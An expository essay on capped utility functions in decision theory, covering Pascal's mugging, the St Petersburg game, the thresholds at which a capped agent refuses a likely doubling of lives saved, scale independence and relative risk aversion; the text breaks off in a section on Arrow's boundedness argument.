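# Capped utility functions and the refusal of likely large gains

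## What is a capped utility function, and what is the cap for?

A capped utility function sets an upper limit on the score any outcome can receive. Decision theorists have recommended such functions to stop an agent from giving up a reliable good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. The cap also makes the agent turn down a 99% chance of doubling the number of lives it saves, once that number is large.

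### Expected value and expected utility

In decision theory, a gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a rescue team can take the coast road and save 4 people for certain, or take the mountain road, with a 50% chance of saving 9 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected value of the mountain road is the sum of each outcome times its probability: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5 lives. The coast road has an expected value of 4 lives, so a team that maximises expected value takes the mountain road.

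Expected utility adds a step in which the team uses a utility function, u(n), to convert the number of lives saved, n, into a utility before multiplying by the probabilities. If u(n) = √n, saving 4 people has a utility of 2, saving 9 has a utility of 3, and saving nobody has a utility of 0. The mountain road then has an expected utility of 1.5 and the coast road has 2, so the team now takes the coast road, although the facts and the probabilities have not changed.

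Utility numbers have no natural unit and no natural zero. Multiply all the utilities in the example by 7 and add 3, and the coast road scores 17 and the mountain road 13.5. The gap is seven times as wide and the coast road still wins. In general, if v(n) = a·u(n) + b, with a positive, then the expected utility of any gamble on the new scale is a times its old value plus b, because the probabilities sum to 1. The ranking of gambles stays as it was. So we can always set u(0) = 0, and we can give a cap whatever number is convenient: a cap of 1 and a cap of 1,000 may describe the same agent. (Multiplying the lives themselves, and not the utilities, is a different operation and can change what the agent chooses.)

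### Diminishing marginal utility and two kinds of cap

With u(n) = √n, the first life saved adds 1 to the total, the second adds about 0.41, and the hundred-and-first adds about 0.05. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of a good adds something, but less than the unit before it. Daniel Bernoulli (1738), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, argued that this holds for money, observing that a poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from the same gain. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats but needs two thousand more to buy his freedom, and so values the second sum very highly.

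Diminishing marginal utility does not by itself produce a cap. The square root of n grows more and more slowly, but it exceeds any given level if n is large enough. A capped function never exceeds a certain level U, and it can stay within that limit in two ways.

A hard cap lets utility rise to U and then holds it there. With an asymptotic cap, utility keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts, getting as close to U as you like but never reaching it. The standard example is u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), where U is 1 and k is the number of additional lives it takes to close about 63% of the remaining gap to U. The table compares the square root with a hard cap at 1,000 lives and an asymptotic cap with k = 1,000.

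| Lives saved | No cap: √n | Hard cap: n/1,000, at most 1 | Asymptotic cap: 1 − e^(−n/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 2,000 | 44.7 | 1 | 0.865 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.99995 |

An agent with the hard cap is indifferent between saving 1,000 people and saving 10,000, even when it could do either for certain without giving anything up. That is hard to defend, and the asymptotic function avoids it because more lives always score higher. Houshalter (2015), in *Against Expected Utility*, a blog post that attacks the whole approach, dismisses the asymptote as "just a continuous bound". This is unfair for choices between certain outcomes, which the asymptotic agent always gets right, but Houshalter has a point about gambles. Those choices depend on how much more a large prize scores than a moderate one, and near the top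 of either curve the difference is tiny.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known reason for capping a utility function is a thought experiment in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies religious belief. A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. With three arrows the number is already a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers tall, and with four it is incomparably larger. You surely think the stranger is lying, but even a tiny probability that the threat is real, multiplied by that many deaths, may far outweigh the loss of five dollars.

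Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the story as a dialogue, with an offer in place of the threat and figures that are easier to follow. Pascal's utility function is uncapped and counts happy days, so two thousand days are twice as good as one thousand. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he has them and will keep his promise. At those odds, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days is worth exactly as much as the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected surplus of nearly 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

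In symbols, let the agent have s for certain, and let the offer be a prize N with probability q and nothing otherwise. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the offer when

q · u(N) > u(s), or equivalently u(N) > u(s)/q.

If u has no cap, then for any s and any q above zero, some N satisfies the inequality. If the agent fixes q first, however low, the mugger can then name a large enough N. The argument uses no infinite values, since a function such as u(n) = n has no upper limit but is finite for every finite n. Objections to Pascal's original wager that depend on the oddities of infinite value therefore don't apply to the mugging, as the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue points out.

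One could reply that q ought to fall as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way at first, giving the mugger perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres and much less of returning with 20,000. Later he settles, perhaps mistakenly, on a single probability that the mugger will honour any promise, however extravagant. If utility is proportional to n and q shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, the product q · N stays below a fixed limit however large the promise, and a large enough certain good will outweigh any such offer. Yudkowsky doubts that q can fall so fast, because of Occam's razor. If simpler hypotheses deserve higher probability, then the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of its description. Since 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write down, the size of the threat can grow faster than its probability falls.

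A cap blocks the mugging without settling that dispute. Since u(N) never exceeds U, the offer is never worth more than qU, and the agent refuses every prize, however large, if qU is no greater than u(s). With the asymptotic function from the table, saving one person for certain is worth about 0.001. An offer at Bostrom's odds is worth at most one ten-quadrillionth, about ten trillion times less, whatever the value of N. This agent will not give up one certain life for any prize with a probability below about 1 in 1,000. If that seems too cautious, raising k lowers the threshold, to about 1 in a billion when k is a billion lives.

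An agent whose utility is capped above but can fall without limit is still vulnerable to threats of enormous loss, such as the one Yudkowsky's mugger makes. Alice Blair (2025), in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, therefore defends a utility function with both a maximum and a minimum. When the choice is about how many lives to save, utility already has a minimum, because the worst outcome is saving nobody and u(0) = 0.

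### The St Petersburg game

Caps are much older than the mugging and go back to a puzzle that Nicolas Bernoulli sent to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728, in a letter that Richard Pulskamp translated for *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In his version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player receives 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and twice as much for each further toss. Each possible outcome adds one half to the expected value (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4, and so on), and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Cramer wrote that no person of good sense would give 20 coins to play.

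Cramer's remedy was a hard cap. He assumed that any sum above 2^24 coins, about 16.8 million, gives no more pleasure than 2^24 coins. The first 24 outcomes then contribute half a coin each, 12 in all, and the remaining outcomes together contribute 1, so the game is worth 13 coins. He admitted that 100 million does please a person more than 10 million, though not ten times more. In a postscript he tried the square root of the sum instead, which has no cap, and got a price of less than 3 coins.

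Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed a logarithmic utility function, in which every doubling of a sum adds the same utility. The modern version of the game pays 2, 4, 8 coins and so on. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (Yukalov, 2021) gives the game's expected logarithmic utility as 2 ln 2, the utility of 4 coins for certain. Here, diminishing marginal utility seems to be enough without a cap.

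In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that changing the prizes brings the problem back. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example in which the game pays $100 if heads first comes up on toss one, $10,000 on toss two, $100 million on toss three, and in general 10^(2^n) dollars on toss n. An agent that values money by its logarithm to base 10 assigns these prizes utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The same problem arises for every uncapped function, because for each n there is a prize with utility of at least 2^n, and a game that pays those prizes has infinite expected utility. If u is capped at U, no such list of prizes exists, and the game's expected utility is at most U whatever it pays. Menger concluded that only capped functions avoid the problem.

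Economists largely accepted this. According to the encyclopedia's current entry on the paradox, Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1970 that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded because the St Petersburg problem requires it. Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, quotes Paul Samuelson's verdict that Menger's paper "stands above all criticism", but disagrees. He argues, as he had in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), that Menger counted the player's expected gain but left out the ticket price. On a logarithmic scale, paying one's whole fortune for a ticket reduces utility by an infinite amount, which gives the player a reason not to do it. Peters also noticed that the smallest prize in Menger's version is more than six times the player's wealth, so a player who stakes everything he owns cannot end up poorer.

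The second observation does count against Menger, who thought it obvious that no normal person would stake his fortune on such a game. But neither point defends uncapped utility in general. At any price short of the whole fortune, the loss is finite and the expected gain is still infinite. The infinite loss from ruin also comes from using the logarithm of money as the utility function. An agent that counts lives, with u(0) = 0, loses only the finite amount u(s) by giving up a stake of s lives, so an infinite expected utility would outweigh any stake it has.

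Blair gives two arguments for caps in addition to the St Petersburg game and the mugging. The first is a proof by Vann McGee that an uncapped agent can be led to accept an infinite series of attractive bets that together guarantee a loss. The second comes from introspection. When Blair imagines a utopia and tries to improve it further, the improvements seem to shrink towards an optimum. On this view the cap describes what the agent values, whereas Houshalter treats it as a device for producing the behaviour we want and judges it by whether it does so.

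Nicolas Bernoulli raised a doubt of that kind in a 1728 reply to Cramer. He argued that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are nearly certain to lose, not because a vast sum pleases them little more than a large one. He proposed counting sufficiently small probabilities as zero. For example, ignoring every prize above 8 coins, because the chance of winning one is only 1 in 16, would make the game worth 2 coins. He conceded that nobody could say exactly where to draw the line. Cramer took up this point in his answer, saying that he could ask himself how much wealth would content him but could never determine at what point a probability becomes nothing.

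Cramer's cap is therefore easier to place, but it limits the value of a prize based on its size, whatever its probability. Nearly three centuries later, Houshalter complained that a cap meant to make an agent ignore improbable prizes would "just make it stop caring about big rewards, regardless of the probability".

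## When does a capped agent refuse a 99% chance of doubling?

Houshalter supports that complaint in *Against Expected Utility* with the example of an agent that has an asymptotic utility function with a cap of around 1,000. The agent is now in a world where it saves a thousand people in situations where it would once have saved one. Further lives add very little utility near the cap, so saving 2,000 people "might have only 0.001% more utility" than saving 1,000.

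The agent can save 1,000 people for certain, or it can gamble on a 99% chance of saving 2,000, with a 1% chance of saving nobody. If 1,000 lives have a utility of 1 and 2,000 lives have a utility of 1.00001, the gamble's expected utility is 0.99 × 1.00001, or about 0.99. The agent therefore chooses to save the 1,000, although the gamble would save 1,980 people on average. Houshalter calls this "the exact opposite situation of Pascal's mugging", since the agent is turning down a large and almost certain reward.

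The 0.001% is an assumption, and it is far too small for most smooth curves with a cap of that size, so agents with those curves accept the gamble at 1,000 lives. But once the stake is large enough, every agent with a capped utility function refuses a 99% chance of doubling it, or of any larger prize.

### The conditions for refusing

Let n be the stake, N the prize, and p the risk of failure. If the gamble fails, the agent saves nobody and gets u(0) = 0, so the gamble's expected utility is (1 − p) · u(N). The agent refuses when

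(1 − p) · u(N) < u(n).

For a 99% chance of doubling the stake, this becomes 0.99 · u(2n) < u(n), which we can rewrite as

u(2n)/u(n) < 1/0.99 ≈ 1.0101.

So the agent refuses when the second n lives would raise its utility by less than about 1.01%. Houshalter's 0.001% is about a thousand times smaller than that threshold. With a gain that small, the agent would refuse even a 99.99% chance of doubling, and would accept only if the risk of failure were below about 1 in 100,000.

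That risk also best explains what "0.001% more utility" means. With u(0) = 0, the percentage describes which gambles the agent would accept, and it doesn't imply that the agent thinks the second thousand people hardly matter. Alex Mennen made this point in a comment on Armstrong's *Mean of quantiles* (2015), a post about a different way of ranking gambles. Mennen described an agent that thinks an outcome with twice as many happy people is twice as good, but ranks gambles by the expected value of some other increasing function of the number of happy people, such as the arctangent. The arctangent has a cap, so this agent will refuse the doubling at large stakes.

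A prize bigger than 2n might still persuade an agent that refuses to double. But, as with the mugger's offer, no prize is large enough if the chance of success times U is no more than u(n). The chance of success is now 1 − p, so an agent with an asymptotic cap refuses every prize when

p ≥ 1 − u(n)/U.

The right-hand side is the largest acceptable risk, and it equals the fraction of the maximum utility that the agent does not yet have. Suppose the agent's stake already gives it 99% of the maximum. It can gain at most 1% of the maximum by gambling and can lose 99%, so it will not gamble unless the risk of failure is below 1%.

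The agent refuses every prize if the chance of success is below u(n)/U. For the exponential function 1 − e^(−n/k) with k = 1,000, this threshold is about 1 in 1,000 when one certain life is at stake, which is why the agent turns down Pascal's mugger. With 4,605 lives at stake, the threshold is 99%.

Houshalter's claim that a capped agent stops caring about big rewards "regardless of the probability" is therefore too broad. With one life at stake, the agent with k = 1,000 prefers a 1% chance of saving 2,000 people to saving one person for certain, because the gamble has more than eight times the expected utility. As the stake grows, the agent requires a higher chance of success.

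### Why this happens with every cap

Let u be any increasing function with a cap, and let U be the lowest level that u never exceeds. As n grows, u(n) gets arbitrarily close to U, since otherwise there would be a lower level that u never exceeds. So u(n)/U tends to 1, and the largest acceptable risk, 1 − u(n)/U, tends to 0. For any risk above zero, whether 1% or one in a billion, there is some stake beyond which the agent will not take that risk for any prize.

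Since u is increasing and never exceeds U, the ratio u(2n)/u(n) lies between 1 and U/u(n). As n grows, u(n) approaches U, so both U/u(n) and the ratio tend to 1. Once the ratio is below 1.0101, the agent refuses a 99% chance of doubling. The same argument works for a prize ten times or a million times the stake.

The proof assumes only that u increases and has a cap. It does not require a smooth curve or marginal utility that always diminishes. If an agent's utility barely changes between 100 and 200 lives but climbs steeply between 300 and 600, the agent may refuse the doubling at 100 lives, accept it at 300, and refuse it for good at some higher stake. But once an agent would refuse the gamble however large the prize, it would also do so at every higher stake, because the largest risk it would accept for any prize never rises as the stake grows.

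The proof does not show how large the stake must be before the agent refuses. An agent with the utility function 1 − 1/(n + 1)² reaches 99% of its maximum utility after saving 9 people, while one with the exponential function and a k of one trillion lives reaches 99% after saving about 4.6 trillion people.

### Where the refusal starts on five curves

We need specific curves to calculate numbers. The curves below all have a cap of 1 and a k of 1,000, and the first few lives each add about one-thousandth of the cap. If we rescaled the cap to 1,000, the first lives would count for about one each, which seems the most natural way to read a cap "around 1,000". The curves differ in how sharply they bend and how quickly they approach the cap afterwards.

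For the exponential function, the condition has a neat solution. Since 1 − e^(−2n/k) = (1 − e^(−n/k)) · (1 + e^(−n/k)), dividing u(2n) by u(n) leaves

u(2n)/u(n) = 1 + e^(−n/k).

The agent refuses the gamble when doubling would multiply its utility by less than 1/0.99. This happens when e^(−n/k) is less than 1/99, which means n is greater than k · ln 99. With k = 1,000, the agent refuses the doubling above about 4,595 lives.

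The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(n/k), approaches its cap faster. Its ratio u(2n)/u(n) equals 2/(1 + u(n)²), so the agent refuses when u(n)² is above 0.98, which happens above about 2,644 lives. The function n/(n + k) approaches its cap much more slowly. It is halfway there at 1,000 lives and still 1% short at 99,000. Its ratio is 2(n + k)/(2n + k), so the agent refuses the doubling only when n is above 49k, which is 49,000 lives. The table also includes the hard cap from the previous section and an arctangent curve of the kind Mennen mentioned, scaled to start at the same slope as the others.

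| Utility function, with k = 1,000 | Extra utility of 2,000 lives over 1,000 | Stake above which the agent refuses a 99% chance of doubling | Stake above which the agent refuses a 99% chance of any prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap: n/k, at most 1 | 0% | 990 | 990 |
| tanh(n/k) | 26.6% | 2,644 | 2,647 |
| 1 − e^(−n/k) | 36.8% | 4,595 | 4,605 |
| (2/π) · arctan(πn/2k) | 25.8% | 20,455 | 40,525 |
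| n/(n + k) | 33.3% | 49,000 | 99,000 |

With the exponential function, the agent starts refusing a 99% chance of doubling at a stake of 4,595 lives, and at 4,605 it starts refusing a 99% chance of saving any larger number. The two thresholds are close because doubling a stake of that size already takes the agent nearly to the cap, so a bigger prize adds very little utility. At a stake of 4,600, the agent turns down a 99% chance of saving 9,200 people but would accept a 99% chance of saving 9,900. At 5,000, it would rather save those 5,000 than take a 99% chance of saving everyone on Earth.

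With the utility function n/(n + k) and k = 1,000, there is a 50,000-life range of stakes, from 49,000 to 99,000, in which the agent refuses a 99% chance of doubling but would accept the same odds for a large enough prize. For example, an agent that could save 60,000 people for certain refuses a 99% chance of saving 120,000, but accepts if the prize is above about 154,000. At a stake of 98,000, the prize has to exceed 9.8 million, a hundred times the stake. At 99,000, the agent refuses however large the prize is.

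Lowering the risk also raises the stake an agent will gamble much more on some curves than on others. An agent with the exponential function refuses to double at risk p when the stake is above k · ln((1 − p)/p). Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% raises this threshold from 4,595 lives to about 6,900, and even a one-in-a-million risk raises it only to about 13,800. For n/(n + k), the threshold is k · (1/(2p) − 1), and cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% raises it about tenfold, to 499,000 lives.

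### Houshalter's figure

At a stake of 1,000 lives, the agents with the four asymptotic curves all accept a 99% chance of doubling. To accept, they need saving 2,000 people to have at least 1.01% more utility than saving 1,000, and it has between 26% and 37% more. All four would still accept at a 20% risk of failure, and the agent with the exponential function would accept a risk of up to about 27%.

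An exponential curve gives Houshalter's 0.001% only if it bends very sharply. The extra utility is e^(−1,000/k), which equals 0.00001 when k is about 87 lives. If we set the cap of this curve at 1,000, the first few lives count for more than 11 each, and the agent has 99% of the maximum after saving only 400 people, so it is hard to say that its concern for lives runs out at around 1,000. A refusal at 1,000 lives doesn't require such a sharp bend, since any exponential curve with k below about 218 is enough.

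A curve could also rise almost linearly to 1,000 lives and then level off abruptly. This matches the caption to Houshalter's graph, which describes 2,000 as only slightly higher than 1,000 and everything beyond that as basically flat. If the corner is sharp enough, the curve gives a gain of 0.001% while still counting the first lives at about one each. But it is then very nearly a hard cap, and the asymptote makes little difference to any gamble.

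So the example's stake of 1,000 people is too small for an ordinary asymptotic curve. With k still at 1,000, an agent with the exponential function refuses when the stake is 5,000 people, and an agent with n/(n + k) refuses when it is 50,000. The proof shows that every other capped function also has a stake at which the agent refuses.

One commenter under the post objected that Houshalter had set the cap too low, but agreed that capped agents refuse such gambles when the stakes are large enough. The commenter thought they should refuse, and offered a version with much larger numbers, a choice between a guaranteed civilisation of 3^^^3 happy lives and a gamble with a 99% chance of 3^^^^3 happy lives and a 1% chance of extinction. Houshalter leaned towards taking this gamble but was not certain.

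### Refusals without a cap

A cap isn't necessary for an agent to refuse a 99% chance of doubling. Take the logarithmic function u(n) = ln(1 + n), where the added 1 makes u(0) equal to 0. This function has no cap, but doubling a large stake always adds about the same amount of utility, ln 2 or roughly 0.69. As the utility of the stake itself keeps growing, that fixed addition becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it. The agent refuses when

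0.99 · ln(1 + 2n) < ln(1 + n).

For large n we can ignore the added 1s, and the condition becomes ln n > 99 · ln 2, or n > 2^99. That is about 6 × 10^29 lives, more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived. The logarithmic agent never faces such a stake in practice, but in principle it refuses the doubling, as the capped agents do.

Some uncapped functions never lead to this refusal. With u(n) = √n, doubling the stake always multiplies utility by about 1.41, so the agent accepts the doubling at any stake as long as the risk of failure is below about 29%. An agent eventually refuses every worthwhile chance of doubling exactly when u(2n)/u(n) tends to 1. This is true of every capped function and of the logarithm, but not of the square root or any other positive power of n.

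At ordinary stakes, the logarithmic agent can be more cautious than the capped one. With 1,000 lives to lose, it accepts a chance of doubling only if the risk is below about 9%, while the agent with the exponential function and k = 1,000 tolerates about 27%, because ln(1 + n) starts to bend from the first life. An agent's caution about doubling at a given stake depends on the shape of its utility curve around that stake, and a cap far above it may make no difference.

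The cap matters when we let the prize grow. The logarithmic agent accepts a 99% chance of any prize N for which ln(1 + N) is greater than ln(1 + n)/0.99. Such a prize always exists, and it need not be enormous relative to the stake. It must be slightly more than double the stake when the stake is just above 2^99 lives, and slightly more than ten times the stake at 10^99 lives.

Suppose that each agent can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a riskier gamble, with only a 50% chance of saving a larger number. The logarithmic agent accepts the gamble if the prize is above about a million lives. For the agent with the exponential function and k = 1,000, saving 1,000 people already gives 63% of the maximum utility. The gamble's expected utility can't exceed 50% of the maximum, so this agent refuses however large the prize is, even if it is 3^^^^3 lives.

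Only a cap can make an agent refuse a gamble like this no matter how large the prize is, because an agent without a cap accepts any chance above zero if the prize is large enough, as in the mugging.

A contributor to *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes agents that are unwilling to take "obviously good gambles" as timid. The term comes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who define it more narrowly. For them, an agent is timid if there is some slight drop in a payoff's probability that no increase in the payoff's size can make up for. An agent with 10^30 lives at stake and a logarithmic utility function refuses a 99% chance of doubling, which many people would call an obviously good gamble. But it isn't timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because it would accept the gamble if the prize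 were slightly larger. The agent with the exponential function and 5,000 lives at stake is timid in their sense, because no prize could make up for a drop from certainty to 99%.

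## Why do the agent's choices change when every outcome is multiplied?

In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter imagines a world "where all utilities are multiplied by a large number". But the example that follows, with a thousand lives at stake, multiplies the outcomes, which are the numbers of people saved. Multiplying the utilities would not have changed the agent's choices, because the cap would have risen in the same proportion.

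When we multiply the outcomes by 1,000, u(n) becomes u(1,000n). The curve and its cap don't change, but the agent is now choosing between points much further along the curve, where it is flatter.

Houshalter also writes that an asymptote makes you care less and less about getting more utility as you approach it. One commenter corrected this, saying you don't care less about getting utility, but "get less and less utility from more stuff".

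### The same odds at different scales

Take the exponential function u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k) with k = 1,000, and offer the agent a chance of doubling its stake, with nobody saved if the gamble fails. It accepts if the chance of success is above u(n)/u(2n), which for this function is

1/(1 + e^(−n/k)).

| Stake | Chance of success needed to accept a doubling | Response to a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.25% | accepts |
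| 100 | 52.5% | accepts |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | accepts |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | refuses |

At a stake of 10 lives, the agent behaves almost as if it were maximising the expected number of people saved. The sure option has a utility of about 0.00995 and the gamble about 0.0196, nearly twice as much. Multiplying every outcome by 1,000 gives the agent a choice between saving 10,000 people for certain and a 99% chance of saving 20,000. The sure option now has a utility of about 0.99995 and the gamble about 0.99, so the agent refuses the gamble.

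Houshalter's own multiplication, from one life to 1,000, reverses this agent's response only at lower odds, such as a 60% chance of doubling.

Outcome scaling can change the agent's choices because it puts more lives at stake. Changing the unit of measurement does not affect them. If we count in thousands of lives, the stake of 10,000 becomes 10, but k also falls from 1,000 to 1, so the required chance is still 99.995%.

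### Should choices depend on scale?

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that multiplying every outcome should not change an agent's choices. His principle of Scale Independence holds that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply the value of every outcome in both by the same positive number. He compares a guaranteed value of 1 with a 90% chance of a value of 2. He doesn't say which is better, but he thinks that whatever general principles settle the question should give the same answer if the values were 2 and 4, or 1,000 and 2,000.

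Wilkinson accepts that Scale Independence can fail for dollars or apples, since your first apple may well be worth more to you than your hundredth. But he is concerned with moral value, and he assumes totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of all the value in it. An extra life then adds the same amount however many lives there already are. He notes that expected utility with a capped function violates Scale Independence, and he considers this a good reason to reject such functions.

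Mennen's agent with the arctangent function agrees with totalism about every outcome but still violates Scale Independence. The equal value of each life therefore isn't enough to establish the principle. Ruling out the agent's attitude to risk requires a further premise.

Wilkinson's other argument starts from totalism, which, as he understands it, gives value no natural unit. Outcomes with values of 1 and 2 could equally have values of 1,000 and 2,000 on another scale. An agent that judges gambles differently when the values are multiplied must therefore be using some fact about the outcomes that totalism doesn't supply. Wilkinson calls this "double-dipping". One could reply that lives come in natural units, and that k is a number of lives. Wilkinson considers a version of totalism with a fixed unit, but finds it less parsimonious and sees no independent reason to adopt it.

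This argument is effective against someone who hopes to derive the cap from totalism and a general theory of rationality, because neither contains a number like k. It is weaker against someone who regards k as part of their own attitude to risk and never claimed to derive it from anything else.

### Which utility functions are immune?

If multiplying every outcome by the same amount never changes an agent's choices, the agent must require the same chance of success to gamble on a doubling, whatever the stake. If it required 60% at one stake and 80% at another, it would accept a 70% chance at the first and refuse it at the second, so scaling the outcomes would change its choice.

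No increasing, capped function with a finite utility at zero can keep the required chance the same at every stake. With u(0) = 0, the required chance is u(n)/u(2n), which tends to 1 for any capped function as n grows. If it were the same at every stake, it would have to be 1 everywhere. Saving 2n people would then score no higher than saving n, so the function would not be increasing.

To find the functions that are immune, suppose that multiplying every outcome by c never changes a choice. Then u(cn) and u(n) rank all gambles alike. Two utility functions that do this can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, because the agent's choices fix the utility of each outcome relative to any two others. So for every positive c there are numbers a and b, which may depend on c but not on n, such that

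u(cn) = a · u(n) + b.

Let u′ be the slope of u and u″ the rate at which the slope changes. (The proof is shorter if we assume that both exist, but the result holds for every continuous increasing function.) Differentiating with respect to n, once and then again, gives

c · u′(cn) = a · u′(n) and c² · u″(cn) = a · u″(n).

Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates a. If we then multiply both sides by −n, we get

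−cn · u″(cn)/u′(cn) = −n · u″(n)/u′(n).

The two sides are the same quantity, calculated at cn on the left and at n on the right. Since c can be any positive number, the quantity must have the same value at every stake. Call that value r. Then u″(n)/u′(n) = −r/n, which means that the slope u′(n) is proportional to n^(−r). Integrating the slope leaves three kinds of function, apart from a positive multiplier and an added constant:

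- If r is below 1, u(n) = n^(1−r), a positive power of n.
- If r is exactly 1, u(n) = ln n.
- If r is above 1, u(n) = −1/n^(r−1), a negative power of n.

The positive powers of n are finite at zero but have no cap, so an agent that uses one as its utility function is vulnerable to Pascal's mugger. If u(n) = √n (r = ½), the agent would give up one certain life for a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of more than 10^32 lives.

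An agent whose choices don't change with scale can still refuse good odds. With u(n) = n^0.01, the agent requires a 99.3% chance of success before it will gamble on doubling the number of people saved, however many lives are at stake. It therefore prefers saving one person for certain to a 99% chance of saving two. Its choices are consistent across scales because it is already extremely cautious when a single life is at stake.

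The logarithm has no cap, and ln 0 is minus infinity. (The function ln(1 + n) from the previous section is finite at zero, and the added 1 is enough to lose the immunity.)

Negative powers do have a cap. If u(n) = −1/n, utility rises towards 0 as n grows but never reaches it. But utility also falls to minus infinity as n approaches zero, so the agent rejects any gamble with any chance of saving nobody. However many people are at stake, it refuses a 99% chance of doubling the number saved, and it would still refuse a 99.9999999% chance.

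The agent with u(n) = −1/n accepts some gambles when failure leaves some people alive, and multiplying every outcome by the same number doesn't change its choices. If it could save 1,000 people for certain, it would instead accept a 99% chance of saving 2,000 as long as at least 20 people survived a failure. If it could save a million for certain or gamble on saving two million at the same odds, it would require about 20,000 survivors, which is the same proportion.

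### Relative risk aversion

The quantity that has to stay constant, −n · u″(n)/u′(n), is relative risk aversion. As HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* explains, economists also use absolute risk aversion, −u″(n)/u′(n), which leaves out the factor n. Absolute risk aversion measures aversion to gambles over a fixed amount, such as 10 lives either way, and relative risk aversion measures it for gambles over a fixed proportion of the stake, such as a tenth.

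*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) gives the standard approximation for small gambles. An agent would give up a fraction of the expected outcome to avoid the risk, and this fraction is about half the agent's relative risk aversion, multiplied by the variance and divided by the square of the mean. For an even chance of gaining or losing a tenth of the stake, the fraction is relative risk aversion divided by 200.

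The exponential function has a relative risk aversion of n/k. With k = 1,000, the agent would give up about 0.05% of a stake of 100 lives to avoid this gamble, and about 0.5% of a stake of 1,000 lives. At 10,000 lives the approximation gives 5%, which is too high because the gamble is no longer small compared with k. The exact figure is 4.3%, or about 434 lives.

Vaidanis and Kountouris also remark that an agent whose preferences don't depend on the scale of outcomes has a linear utility function. If scaling means multiplication, this is too narrow, because the square root and every other function with constant relative risk aversion also give such preferences.

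| Utility function | Relative risk aversion | Cap | Utility of saving nobody | Do choices survive outcome scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √n | ½ | none | 0 | yes |
| ln n | 1 | none | minus infinity | yes |
| −1/n | 2 | 0 | minus infinity | yes |
| ln(1 + n) | n/(n + 1), rising towards 1 | none | 0 | no |
| n/(n + k) | 2n/(n + k), rising towards 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 − e^(−n/k) | n/k, rising without limit | 1 | 0 | no |

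When n is much larger than k, n/(n + k) is approximately 1 − k/n, which ranks gambles in the same way as −1/n. So when every possible outcome is large, the agent behaves almost like one with utility −1/n, whose choices don't change when every outcome is multiplied. The agent still refuses likely large gains because failure takes it to zero, where n/(n + k) equals 0 but −1/n falls without limit.

Rising relative risk aversion makes the agent more cautious about a proportional gamble as the outcomes grow, but the agent can still reverse a choice more than once. Suppose an agent with the exponential function and k = 1,000 is choosing between two rescue plans. Plan A has a 14 in 15 chance of saving 200 people and a 1 in 15 chance of saving nobody. Plan B has an 8 in 15 chance of saving 300 and a 7 in 15 chance of saving 100.

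The agent first chooses B, which has an expected utility of 0.183 against 0.169 for A, because B saves more people on average. When every outcome is multiplied by 10, it switches to A, by 0.807 to 0.802, because 2,000 lives already have most of the utility of 3,000. When every outcome is multiplied by 10 again, it returns to B, by 0.99998 to 0.933. At that scale, even B's worse outcome of 10,000 lives is close to the cap, so the only difference that matters is A's chance of saving nobody.

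*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes a theorem, due to David Bell and to Christian Pedersen and Stephen Satchell, about which utility functions rule out this kind of double reversal. Among smooth, concave functions whose absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, only sum-power functions satisfy the multiplicative one-switch rule, which allows a preference between two gambles to reverse at most once as their outcomes are multiplied by a larger and larger factor. The function n/(n + k) meets the theorem's conditions but isn't a sum-power function, so an agent with this function must also have pairs of gambles on which its preference reverses and then reverses back.

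### Arrow's boundedness argument

Relative risk aversion also shows whether a utility function has a cap. Kenneth Arrow gave the conditions in *Aspects of the Theory of Risk-Bearing* (1965) and reprinted the argument in *Essays in the Theory of Risk-Bearing* (1971). If utility has a cap, relative risk aversion cannot tend to a limit below 1 as wealth grows indefinitely. If utility also has a minimum, relative risk aversion cannot tend to a limit above 1 as wealth falls to zero.

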